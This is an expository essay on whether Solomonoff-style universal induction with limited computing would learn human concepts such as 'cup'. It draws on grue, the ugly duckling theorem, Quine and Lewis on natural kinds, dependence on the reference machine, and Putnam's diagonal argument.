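# Would universal induction with limited computing learn the concepts humans use?

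## What the question means and the tools it needs

Universal induction, also called Solomonoff induction, is a theoretical method for predicting data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. Researchers disagree about its merits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say it arguably solves the problem of formalising how to reason from past observations to future ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, concludes that no prediction method can be universal in the sense that advocates of universal induction want.

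Most of that dispute concerns how well the method predicts. A separate question is whether it would pick out the same things people do, such as objects, kinds and causes. This question matters most for learners with limited time and memory, because no computer can carry out universal induction in full.

Suppose a fixed camera looks down on a kitchen counter and sends the brightness of every pixel, many times a second, to a learner that searches for short programs that reproduce the stream. The learner starts with no names for anything. A cup on the counter appears in the stream as a patch of pixels that shift together when someone moves the cup. The patch disappears behind the kettle and comes back with the same outline, and its middle often turns dark soon after the kettle tilts. Each of these is a regularity, a pattern that allows a shorter description or a better prediction. A person uses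 all of them at once by knowing that a cup is there. Would the learner also come to represent cups?

### Three questions about the cup

The question could be about whether the learner predicts as well as someone who has the concept. Rathmanner and Hutter describe how to test this in a method that only continues sequences. The sequence lists items, each followed by a 1 if it is a cup and a 0 if it is not, and ends with a new, unlabelled item. The learner then predicts the next symbol. It passes if it gets the labels right and also predicts what happens when somebody knocks a mug off the counter. Some philosophers would say it then has the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes a view on which the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.

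Someone who wants to inspect or borrow the learner's knowledge will also want its model to contain the concept as a part that an outsider could find and the learner could reuse. This fits a rival view in the same encyclopedia entry, the default one in cognitive science, that concepts are mental representations from which thoughts are built. Good performance does not guarantee that the model has such a part. The entry retells Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer. It can make perfect sense to say that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that it has no representation with that content.

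Programs can have parts that work like concepts. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026), a survey of models that treat human concepts as programs, notes that a programmer can wrap code in a named function, call it from elsewhere and combine it with other functions, much as people build the thought of a pink-striped cow out of concepts they already have. But a short program need not have such parts. *Condensation*, an essay explaining Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, points out that the shortest program for some data may be an "incomprehensible mess" when one hoped for something like a scientific theory. A program could predict the kitchen stream by tracking light and surfaces, without any routine specifically for cups.

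Another question is whether a learner with limited resources acquires the concept before it acquires other regularities. In the kitchen stream, these include the flicker of a fluorescent tube, the fixed noise pattern of the sensor, and the slow movement of sunlight over the tiles. All of them save bits, so a learner with room for only a few regularities might learn them instead of the concept. Parab cites experiments in which three-year-olds learned the meaning of a new word from one example, which sets a demanding standard. Parab also doubts that a representation can be separated from the procedure that learns it under limited resources. If that doubt is right, we could infer little about what a limited learner acquires first from finding a cup routine in an unlimited learner's model.

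From here on, a concept is a reusable part of a learner's model that groups cases and supports predictions about them. This definition follows the representation view and keeps the question about prediction separate from the question about parts. A human-relevant concept is one that people use because it serves their predictions, actions or communication. Its boundaries may well be vague. According to prototype theory, which psychologists developed in the 1970s, concepts have no strict definitions, and a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the associated properties. That would help explain why people judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a plum and classify it as a fruit faster. A learner's concept could therefore match the human one for mugs but differ for soup bowls with handles.

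### Programs, bits and codes

A program is a sequence of symbols, written in a formal language, that gives a machine step-by-step instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple kind of machine that carries out such instructions, with a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other such machine when given a description of it as part of their input. An ordinary computer can do the same, if we imagine adding memory whenever it runs short. The reference machine is the universal machine, or programming language, used to measure the length of programs. The lengths depend to some degree on which reference machine is used.

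The unit of length is the bit. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight such options carries three bits. In general, an outcome of probability p carries −log₂ p bits.

The same formula gives the length of a good code. For example, objects might appear on the counter one at a time: a cup with probability 1/2, a plate with probability 1/4, and a knife or a kettle with probability 1/8 each. We can give them the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a run of digits into codewords without separators. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3, exactly −log₂ of the probabilities. The average length is 1.75 bits per object, compared with 2 bits for a code with codewords of equal length.

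That average is also the Shannon entropy of the source, H = −Σ p log₂ p, the expected information per outcome. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no prefix code can have a shorter average length. In practice, −log₂ p is usually not a whole number. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) includes the standard remedy, which is to round it up to the next whole number. A prefix code with those lengths always exists, and the rounding adds less than one bit per outcome.

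Conversely, every prefix code implies a set of probabilities, because if each digit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a codeword of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L). In this sense, short descriptions and high probabilities are interchangeable. Sterkenburg concludes that something is simple only relative to some way of describing things, just as it is probable only relative to some probability distribution.

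### The shortest program and the two-part code

Shannon's measure needs a source with known probabilities. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure for a single string of digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row. A program that outputs this string needs a short loop and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits.

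Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. Fewer than one string in 2^k can therefore have a complexity below n−k. For example, when k = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

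No program can compute K(x) for every x. We can keep searching for shorter programs that output x, but in general we cannot tell whether the shortest one we have found is the shortest that exists.

If a computable rule gives the probabilities of a source's outcomes, their expected Kolmogorov complexity equals the source's entropy to within a constant. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) traces that constant to the length of the program for the rule. For single objects, the two measures can differ greatly. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) consider a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, but each message could be a string of any complexity.

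Neither number separates pattern from accident, but a two-part code does. It first states a model, then states the data with the model's help. Reduce the kitchen stream to one digit per frame, 1 when the mug is in view and 0 when it is not, and record a million frames. If the model treats every frame as a fresh coin toss, the second part of the code takes a million bits. Suppose, though, that the digit changes about once in a hundred frames, at unpredictable moments. A better model is then "same as the last frame, except with probability 1/100". It lowers the entropy to about 0.08 bits per frame, so the second part takes only about 81,000 bits. Stating the model might take a few hundred bits.

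The model could also list the moment of every change. The second part would then be empty, but the total would not fall, because the 81,000 bits would only have moved into the model. This is why the length of the model matters as well as the total. In Kolmogorov's approach, as Grünwald and Vitányi present it, the meaningful information in a string lies in the simplest model whose two-part total does not exceed K(x), with a little slack allowed in practice. In the kitchen example, that model describes persistence, and the exact moments of change count as noise. Persistence is a real regularity about the mug, but nothing in the model corresponds to a mug's shape or use.

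### The universal prior

A compact record of the past is not enough to make a prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. We observe that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and want to predict where it takes 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. For example, f(x) = x gives 0, while f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the observations but gives 9.

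A learner that weighs all the fitting functions equally will never favour one prediction about 0 over another, however many other values it observes. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that earlier learning problems cannot supply this bias on their own, because carrying lessons from one problem to the next is itself a learning problem that needs its own bias.

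Universal induction gets its bias from program length. Its starting probabilities, before any data arrive, are the universal prior:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

The sum leaves out copies of a program that only add unused digits at the end. Programs in this setting may run forever, adding to their output as they go.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the weight 2^(−length) from an assumption that looks neutral: all binary strings of some large fixed length are equally probable inputs to the reference machine. A program that needs only ten digits works whatever digits follow it, so it accounts for one in 2^10 of those strings. A program that needs eleven digits accounts for half as many. Treating the inputs equally therefore favors short programs. Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when coin tosses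 supply its input.

A toy example with three programs shows how prediction works. The program lengths are assumed, and the output is again one digit per frame for the mug.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 … |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 … |

The probability that the digit b follows the data x is M(xb)/M(x), the weight of the programs that fit x followed by b divided by the weight of the programs that fit x. If the first digit is 1, all three programs fit, so M(1) = 4/32 + 2/32 + 1/32 = 7/32. Only A and C continue with another 1, so M(11) = 5/32, and the probability that the next digit is 1 is 5/7, or about 0.71.

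If the second and third digits are also 1, B is ruled out. A and C remain, with weights of 4/32 and 1/32. A predicts that the fourth digit will be 1 and C predicts 0, so the learner gives probability 4/5 to a 1 and 1/5 to a 0. If the fourth digit is 0, A is ruled out too, and C, which began with the smallest weight, makes all further predictions alone.

The full method does the same with infinitely many programs. Some competing program always fits the digits seen so far, so the learner never reaches the certainty of the toy case. Some programs also print x and then never add another digit, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can sum to slightly less than one.

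M is directly relevant only to the question about prediction. It is a mixture of countless programs, so we have to decide where in it to look for the concept of a cup. The natural place is the heaviest surviving programs, but two of them could make almost identical predictions while having quite different parts.

### What "values" means

"Values" will mean what a designer or user wants from the learner, including moral aims, practical aims and simply accurate prediction. For example, the same video stream from the kitchen camera might serve a company that stores video and wants to recover every pixel. It might also serve the maker of a dishwashing robot, who needs to know where the handles are and what will break, or a café owner who wants to know how many cups have gone missing. The sensor's noise pattern matters a good deal to the video company but hardly at all to the café owner.

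Wants of this kind can influence the learner when someone chooses what the camera records, which learner to build, or which loss function to use, meaning a rule that scores how bad each possible error is. They also shape the target concepts, because human-relevant concepts owe their place in human thought to what people want to predict, do and tell one another.

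## Why similarity depends on the choice of terms, 1946 to 1969

A concept groups cases, so learning the concept of a cup requires treating some things as alike and others as different. The philosopher Nelson Goodman and the physicist Satosi Watanabe each argued that observation and logic alone cannot establish which things are alike. Most people would assume instead that the likeness is already in the data and that a good enough learner would find it.

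### Grue

Goodman raised his problem in 1946 and gave it its best-known form in his 1955 book, *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green, so we conclude that all emeralds are green. This reasoning seems to rest on the principle that a generalisation gains support from its instances. *Goodman’s new riddle of induction*, a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, explains that Goodman attacked this principle with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before that date. A thing doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

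Every emerald examined so far is green and was observed before 2030, so it is also grue. The same stones are therefore instances of two generalisations, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first new emerald dug up in 2030 should be green if the first generalisation is true and blue if the second is. Nobody expects it to be blue, but if support comes from instances alone, the two generalisations are equally supported.

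Goodman introduced a second word, bleen, to answer the objection that grue is contrived because its definition mentions a date and green needs no such definition. Bleen swaps the two colours in the definition of grue.

| Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| Grue: green if observed before 2030, otherwise blue | Green: grue if observed before 2030, otherwise bleen |
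| Bleen: blue if observed before 2030, otherwise green | Blue: bleen if observed before 2030, otherwise grue |

The two columns have the same form. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would find those words simple and would have to mention a date to define "green". The complexity of grue's definition counts against it only if we have already chosen green and blue as our starting terms. Program length is one proposed way to rank the two hypotheses, but it also depends on a starting vocabulary, which is set by the choice of reference machine.

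Some philosophers have looked for a fact that breaks the symmetry between green and grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* (Warren, 2021) describes a popular attempt. An emerald that someone has already observed would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue, since a green thing that nobody observes before the date is not grue. Being grue thus seems to depend on observation in a way that being green does not. But a speaker of the other language could insist that the stone would have stayed grue, and so would have been blue. This sounds perverse, but refuting it requires knowing which properties of a stone stay fixed when its history changes, and we seem to learn that by induction.

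Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's puzzle needs a perfect symmetry between "green" and "grue". To keep that symmetry, we would have to rewrite the rest of science in grue-like terms, including what we know about light and crystals. Norton thinks the rewritten science would state the same facts in another notation, so induction would have nothing to choose between. This is a good reason to doubt that grue makes prediction impossible. It helps less with the question about concepts, because two learners could agree on all the facts and still have models built from different parts.

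Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have often projected "green", meaning they have used it to generalise from cases they had seen to cases they had not. They have almost never projected "grue". When two generalisations fit the evidence equally well but conflict, Goodman would have us prefer the one whose terms have the better record of past projection.

A drawback of this answer is that it makes what we may reasonably expect of emeralds depend on how people have talked. A community that had always projected "grue" would be just as justified in expecting blue stones in 2030. A learner with no record of past predictions, such as the program behind the kitchen camera on its first day, would have no entrenched terms. It could take over ours by learning from human writing, but then it would share our concepts because we had supplied them, and the match would be no evidence of what efficient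 learning produces unaided.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Watanabe reached a similar conclusion by counting. In *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986), he treated the grue emerald and his own ugly duckling example from the 1960s as cases of one general theorem.

Suppose we measure how similar two things are by counting the predicates they share, where a predicate is anything that is either true or false of a thing. Watanabe proved that if we count all possible predicates, every pair of distinguishable things shares the same number of them, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

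His own example, which the encyclopedia article *Ugly duckling theorem* reproduces, has three objects and two starting features, "first" and "white". Let two white swans and a duckling that is not white swim in a line, with one of the swans in front. If we treat two wordings as one predicate whenever they are true of the same birds, there are eight predicates:

| Predicate | Front swan | Second swan | Duckling |
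|---|---|---|---|
| is first | yes | no | no |
| is white but not first | no | yes | no |
| is not white | no | no | yes |
| is white | yes | yes | no |
| is not first | no | yes | yes |
| is first or not white | yes | no | yes |
| is white or not white | yes | yes | yes |
| is white and not white | no | no | no |

The two swans share "is white" and "is white or not white". The second swan and the duckling share "is not first" and "is white or not white". The front swan and the duckling share "is first or not white" and "is white or not white". Every pair shares exactly two. (Each pair also jointly fails two, which is why some accounts give the figure as four agreements.)

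Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, sets out the general proof. Two things belong to different types whenever some predicate is true of one and false of the other. If there are n types, we specify a predicate by saying whether it is true of each one. These n yes-or-no choices give 2^n predicates. A predicate that two given types share must be true of both, which leaves n−2 choices open, so any two types share 2^(n−2) predicates. By the same reasoning, 2^(n−2) predicates are true of only the first type and 2^(n−2) of only the second. The shared predicates are therefore always a third of those true of at least one of the two types.

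Adding more features does not help. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 types, and any two of them share 2^1022 predicates, whether they differ in one feature or all ten.

"Is first or not white" can be defended in the same way as grue against the many readers who will want to reject it as a trick. If we call a bird "glim" when it is first or not white, then among these three birds, a bird is white exactly when it is first or not glim. Each word can be defined from the other in the same form, so we have no logical ground for calling one of them basic.

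Some philosophers restrict the count anyway, because they think only some predicates stand for real properties. Blumson shows that several natural restrictions fail. If we keep only predicates that are true of something, the shared fraction is still a third. If we keep only the complete description of each type, different types share nothing.

David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, proposed a compromise that allows properties to be joined with "and" whenever something has both, but excludes "not" and "or". Blumson, following John Bacon, finds a flaw in it. If red and square are both properties and some tile is red and square, then red-and-square is a property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", which joins two properties with "or", so Armstrong's rule excludes red. The rule avoids this problem only if each thing has just one property, and then different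 things again share nothing. Blumson does not claim that every restriction must fail.

Watanabe concluded that some pairs of objects can be more similar than others only if we weight the predicates. If "is white" has a weight of 5, and the other three predicates shared by at least two of the birds have a weight of 1 each, the swans have a total weight of 6 in common, and each swan has 2 in common with the duckling. If "is not first" has the weight of 5 instead, and "is white" has a weight of 1, the second swan is closer to the duckling than to the other swan. Watanabe held that the weights express how much importance people attach to each predicate, and that this importance comes from outside logic.

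Logic can still constrain the weights a little. Blumson proposes that a predicate should never weigh more than a narrower one that entails it, so "red or green" should count for no more than "red". This rule seems sensible, but it does not determine whether "is white" should outweigh "is not first", since neither entails the other.

Anyone who builds a learner faces this choice in practice. 37steps, a blog about pattern recognition, introduces the theorem by saying that we need somebody with a good idea about which features to choose. The no-free-lunch theorem, a later result in machine learning, raises a related problem about the choice of learning method. This leaves the question of where a learner's weights should come from if nobody chooses them by hand.

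### An inherited sense of similarity

W. V. Quine thought the weights are partly inborn in people. His *Natural Kinds* (1969) connects grue with an older puzzle of Carl Hempel's. A black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. By the same principle, a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, supports the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens. The two claims are logically equivalent, so the leaf seems to be evidence that all ravens are black.

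Quine explained both puzzles the same way. Observed cases support a prediction about new ones only when the predicate picks out a kind, and neither the grue things nor the non-black things form a kind. We recognise kinds through a sense of similarity. Quine argued that this sense must be partly innate, because if all stimuli seemed equally similar at the start, no experience could teach us what to expect from the next one. A learner who judged similarity by Watanabe's unweighted count would be in that position.

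In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that, so far as an inborn sense of similarity suits the world, the fit is presumably a product of natural selection, because animals whose expectations are regularly wrong tend to leave fewer descendants. He also thought that our standards of similarity change as we grow up, and that science eventually replaces some of them with standards that depend on theory. For example, zoologists class the marsupial mouse with the kangaroo, although it looks more like an ordinary mouse.

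Quine's account implies that a learner without human ancestors must get its standard of similarity from another source. A designer could build one in, or training could produce one by penalising bad predictions, as natural selection produced ours. Either way, the standard might differ from ours, because the learner would have different senses and different mistakes would be serious for it. For instance, if the kitchen camera recorded heat instead of visible light, a mug of fresh tea might look more like the kettle than like the same mug an hour later.

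Two such learners would be more likely to agree once both had adopted theoretical standards of similarity, which Quine held to be more objective than the animal sense of similarity. But those standards are for classifying animals and chemical elements, while "cup" belongs to everyday classification, where his account gives less reason to expect agreement.

### Properties that are natural in themselves

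The American philosopher David Lewis thought the difference lay in the world itself. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) cites Quine's essay among the forerunners of his view but does not tie the distinction to human psychology. Lewis accepts that every class of things, however miscellaneous, has a corresponding property, and that any two things therefore share infinitely many properties. He calls a small minority of these properties natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause.

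Naturalness comes in degrees. Blue is more natural than grue, and the properties that fundamental physics describes, such as charge and mass, are the most natural. "Natural" is a technical term here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* points out that calling one property less natural than another does not mean that people were more involved in producing it, so the fact that people make mugs does not make being a mug less natural.

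Lewis applied the idea to objects as well. He compared Bruce, a cat, with the cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Unlike that matter, Bruce has a boundary where the density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly, and he is much more of a centre of causes and effects. A mug on the counter differs in the same ways from a mug-shaped region of air next to it.

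This would make the mug a good candidate for any learner, whatever its ancestry, if natural properties are also the useful ones for prediction. Lewis's account of laws of nature gives some support for this condition. He holds that a regularity is a law if it belongs to the best overall system of truths about the world, and that part of what makes a system good is its simplicity when stated in terms of natural properties. He uses this to explain why physicists discover laws and natural properties together. A learner that searched for simple laws might therefore find natural properties too. But Lewis's account measures simplicity in natural terms, and a learner that measured it in grue-like terms could prefer other laws.

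Lewis also used naturalness to say what a thinker's concepts are, which matters for finding concepts inside a learner. Suppose that one routine in the learner's program has responded to every cup so far. We could interpret it as representing cups, or as representing things that are cups before 2030 and kettles afterwards. Lewis argued that even a complete account of how a thinker would behave on any evidence would not rule out such perverse interpretations. He proposed presuming that the thinker has the more natural concept, so we would interpret the routine as representing cups unless something about the learner counts against it.

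We can use this to describe a learner's concepts, but not to predict which ones it will acquire. Lewis treated the presumption in favour of natural properties as part of what it is for a state to have content at all, and he said explicitly that he was not reporting a psychological tendency of thinkers to favour them.

His view also helps more with objects than with kinds. Blumson, citing Jonathan Schaffer, notes that everyday things do not typically resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties. A china mug and a steel one differ in density and composition, and are alike mostly in that people drink from both. A learner that followed natural boundaries would have good reason to treat each mug as a single thing, but much less reason to put the two mugs in one class and leave out a china sugar bowl.

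## The universal prior and the choice of machine, 1964 onward

Universal induction uses program length to provide the weighting that Goodman and Watanabe could not get from logic. Solomonoff described several versions of the idea in 1964, not all of them rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, worked out the exact mathematics in 1970 and 1971. Their method has a strong guarantee about prediction. The reference machine determines which programs are short, and therefore whether the method also answers Goodman.

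### A bound on losses

The guarantee is about log loss. A predictor that gives probability p to the outcome that occurs loses −log₂ p bits. It loses nothing if it gave that outcome probability 1, and one bit if it gave it probability 1/2. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole.

Sterkenburg derives the guarantee from a simple fact about mixtures. Suppose that predictor i has the initial weight w(i) and gives x the probability μᵢ(x). The mixture then gives x the probability

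M(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each term: M(x) ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x). This property is called dominance. Taking −log₂ of both sides turns it into a bound on losses:

loss of the mixture on x ≤ loss of predictor i on x + log₂(1/w(i)).

The earlier example with three programs shows how this works. Program C was the correct one, with a weight of 1/32, so the learner could lose at most 5 bits more than C, which lost nothing. On the four digits 1, 1, 1, 0 the learner lost 2.19, 0.49, 0 and 2.32 bits, which add up to exactly 5. From then on it lost nothing. (The first loss is large because the three weights add up to only 7/32.)

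If a predictor has a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million frames of kitchen video, that is at most 0.0001 bits per frame on average. If the predictor is always certain and always right, the mixture can give the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less in at most 100 frames, because each such frame adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss. The bound does not limit when those frames occur.

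The bound holds for every sequence. If a computable source produced the data, the mixture's predictions also converge to the source's probabilities with probability 1. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound for any loss function with values between 0 and 1, so it covers both the café owner's losses and the video company's. For example, if the source has a weight of 2^(−100) and a predictor who knew the source would have an expected total loss of 10,000, the mixture's expected total loss is at most about 12,500.

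A universal method has to include every computable predictor in its mixture. The simplest of Solomonoff's versions had trouble doing this because no program can list all the predictors that always give an answer without also listing some that don't. Levin's framework allows predictors that sometimes give no answer. A program can list all the predictors in this wider class, and their mixture also belongs to the class. Up to a constant factor, this mixture is the same as the universal prior defined earlier as a sum over programs. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but we never learn how close the approximation is.

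The bound can be weak for a complex stream. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one image with a complexity of about a million bits. At the start, the bound on the total number of errors is also on the order of a million. Once the learner has seen the image, the bound on future errors drops to a small number, because a program that already has the image only needs to copy it. In the kitchen, the learner would likewise have to learn the pattern of the tiles and the fixed noise of the sensor once.

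### How much the machine matters

The invariance theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between reference machines. Let U and V be two such machines, and let c be the length of an interpreter that makes U behave like V. To produce a string x, U can run the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x. Therefore

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, and likewise M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x).

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse bounds, perhaps with a different constant. Since c does not depend on x, it matters less as x gets longer, and many writers conclude that the choice of machine is unimportant.

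Sterkenburg points out that this depends on what we hold fixed. If we choose two machines and then lengthen the string, the difference between its complexities per digit on the two machines shrinks to zero. But if we choose the string first, we can then find two machines on which its complexities differ by as much as we like. Rathmanner and Hutter also accept that any string has a one-bit program on some universal machine.

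Even a modest constant allows large differences in probability. An interpreter of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) is tiny by the standards of ordinary software, but the theorem would still allow the two machines' probabilities for the same string to differ by a factor of 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits.

### Grue as the shorter program

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, applies this to Goodman's riddle. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever takes six. This difference, which seems to explain why we should expect another 0 after the first ten, depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the string that switches to 1s has the shorter program.

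Suppose some reference machine makes the program for "all emeralds are grue" c bits shorter than the program for "all emeralds are green". Before any data arrive, the odds in favour of grue are 2^c to 1. Both programs assign probability 1 to every observation made before the switching date, so those observations leave the odds unchanged. If c is 20, the odds stay at about a million to one until that date, however many emeralds the learner sees.

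On the switching date, the first new emerald is green. If these were the only two programs, the learner would lose about 20 bits and rule out grue. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a learner to be almost certain of something false as long as this doesn't happen too often.

The bound restricts a machine that favours many versions of grue with different dates. If the program for green has g bits, the learner can give green a probability of 1/2 or less on at most g of the occasions when a green emerald appears. A learner on such a machine therefore cannot keep expecting a switch forever. But the bound does not help someone predict the colour of the next emerald.

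The way we encode the world as digits raises the same problem, which Neth notes but sets aside. An endless string of 1s means that all emeralds are green if we write 1 for green and 0 for blue, but that all emeralds are grue if we write 1 for grue and 0 for bleen. With the second encoding, the simplest program on an ordinary machine would make the prediction that Goodman thought absurd.

### The search for a natural machine

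Defenders of universal induction can reply that gruesome machines are artificial. Rathmanner and Hutter liken a machine that has a one-bit program for some complex string to a computer with a long number wired into its hardware. They propose that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They admit there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. But they think the exact choice has little practical effect, because the complexities measured on any two natural machines will be close.

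This criterion works well against machines that store very long strings, since an interpreter for such a machine would have to contain the string. It works much less well against a machine that favours grue, which needs only a date and a rule for switching. These might add a few dozen bits to the interpreter, which is enough for odds of billions to one, yet the interpreter would still be short by any reasonable standard. A definition of "short" strict enough to exclude grue would also exclude many ordinary programming languages.

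Even on a natural machine, universal induction gives some switching dates more probability than others. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n 1s in a row, the probability of a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Since a million is a simpler number than 982,093, the learner gives more probability to an exception after a million green emeralds than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers often matter in nature and technology, and they note that the probabilities of an exception have a finite sum. They add that we rarely know exactly how many ravens, in their example, we have seen, so in practice the differences between nearby numbers would blur. This seems a sensible way to treat exceptions. Applied to emeralds, it gives every version of grue some weight, with more for a round date than for an arbitrary one. But the result that these weights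 are small assumes a machine with no date built in.

Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest giving the learner a large body of earlier knowledge, perhaps all of science, so that every sequence it has to continue is already long. This helps somewhat. If a program for optics and chemistry already predicts that emeralds are green, that prediction needs no extra bits, and a machine with a special shortcut for grue emeralds may no longer favor grue. But a machine that built the switching date into its treatment of all light would still favor it. All the science we could supply also comes from before that date, so it cannot distinguish between two complete theories that agree until then.

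Another possible reply is to prefer the machine that takes the fewest parts to build. A device that detects green needs a light sensor and a filter, while a device that detects grue also needs a clock. For someone who already trusts ordinary physics, this is a good reason to reject the gruesome machine. It is less effective against Goodman, because the belief that the device without a clock will go on detecting green after 2030 is a prediction of the kind in dispute. The number of parts also depends on what we count as a part.

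In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), the physicist Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by purely mathematical means. He reasoned that an unnatural machine should be hard to imitate. If we feed a universal machine random digits, they will sometimes form an interpreter that makes it behave like another machine, which may later turn into a third in the same way. Machines that need long interpreters will come up rarely. If each machine had a stable share of the time in the long run, those shares would be weights that did not depend on which machine came first. Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all universal machines. The method can work for some smaller sets, but someone then has to choose the set.

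### Whether simplicity does any work

Supporters of universal induction often present it as a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg argued against this in 2016 and again in March 2026. In his view, universal induction is reliable because of dominance, which has no special connection with simplicity.

The derivation of the bound supports him. It requires every predictor to have a positive weight, but it does not use program length. If we swapped the weights of green and grue, the mixture would still dominate both, and only the constants would change.

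Sterkenburg also cites a theorem about feeding the machine tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one. If the coin gives a 1 two-thirds of the time, a program of ten 1s is about a thousand times more probable than a program of ten 0s, although they have the same length. Yet as we vary the universal machine, the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. The direct link between short programs and high probability therefore comes from using a fair coin to represent these priors.

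Rathmanner and Hutter can answer that weights based on program length are still the best choice, because any other reasonable weights give bounds that are about the same or weaker. This is an advantage if we know nothing about the source. But "about the same" means the same up to a constant that depends on the machine, and such a constant was enough to reverse the odds between green and grue.

Any set of weights also corresponds to some code, so every learner prefers simplicity in some sense. Sterkenburg concludes that advice to prefer simple hypotheses has little content until someone says which codes are legitimate, and he extends this caution to claims about simplicity bias in neural networks. For the same reason, if we know only that a learner favours short descriptions, we can't tell whether it will favour cups over sensor noise.

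### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam proved that no method can meet two requirements he set for induction: that it eventually detect every computable pattern, and that a computer be able to carry it out.

The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that the predictor predicts badly. Each digit is 0 if the predictor gives a 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. For example, if the first n digits contain s 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (s+1)/(n+2) that the next digit is 1.

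| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence alternates, so it is easy to continue. But Laplace's rule counts the digits and ignores their order, so it never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2 and loses at least one bit on every digit. Defeating a better predictor would require a more complicated sequence, but that sequence would still be computable, because the predictor is computable and the rule for choosing the digits is simple.

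Universal induction escapes the argument only because it is not computable. We can approximate M(x) from below, but a prediction is the ratio of two such values, and if both are too low, the ratio may be too high or too low. Sterkenburg explains that the approximate predictions eventually settle, but they may get worse on the way, and there is no way to tell when they have settled. Anyone using a prediction must therefore decide when to stop approximating. If they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and it will fail on some computable sequence.

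This poses little practical threat, since nothing in a kitchen arranges events to defeat the program observing it, but it matters more for the claim to universality. Every learner we can build fails on some patterns that another learner could detect, so it has a restrictive inductive bias. Sterkenburg recommends thinking hard about what that bias should be instead of trying to approximate a predictor without one.

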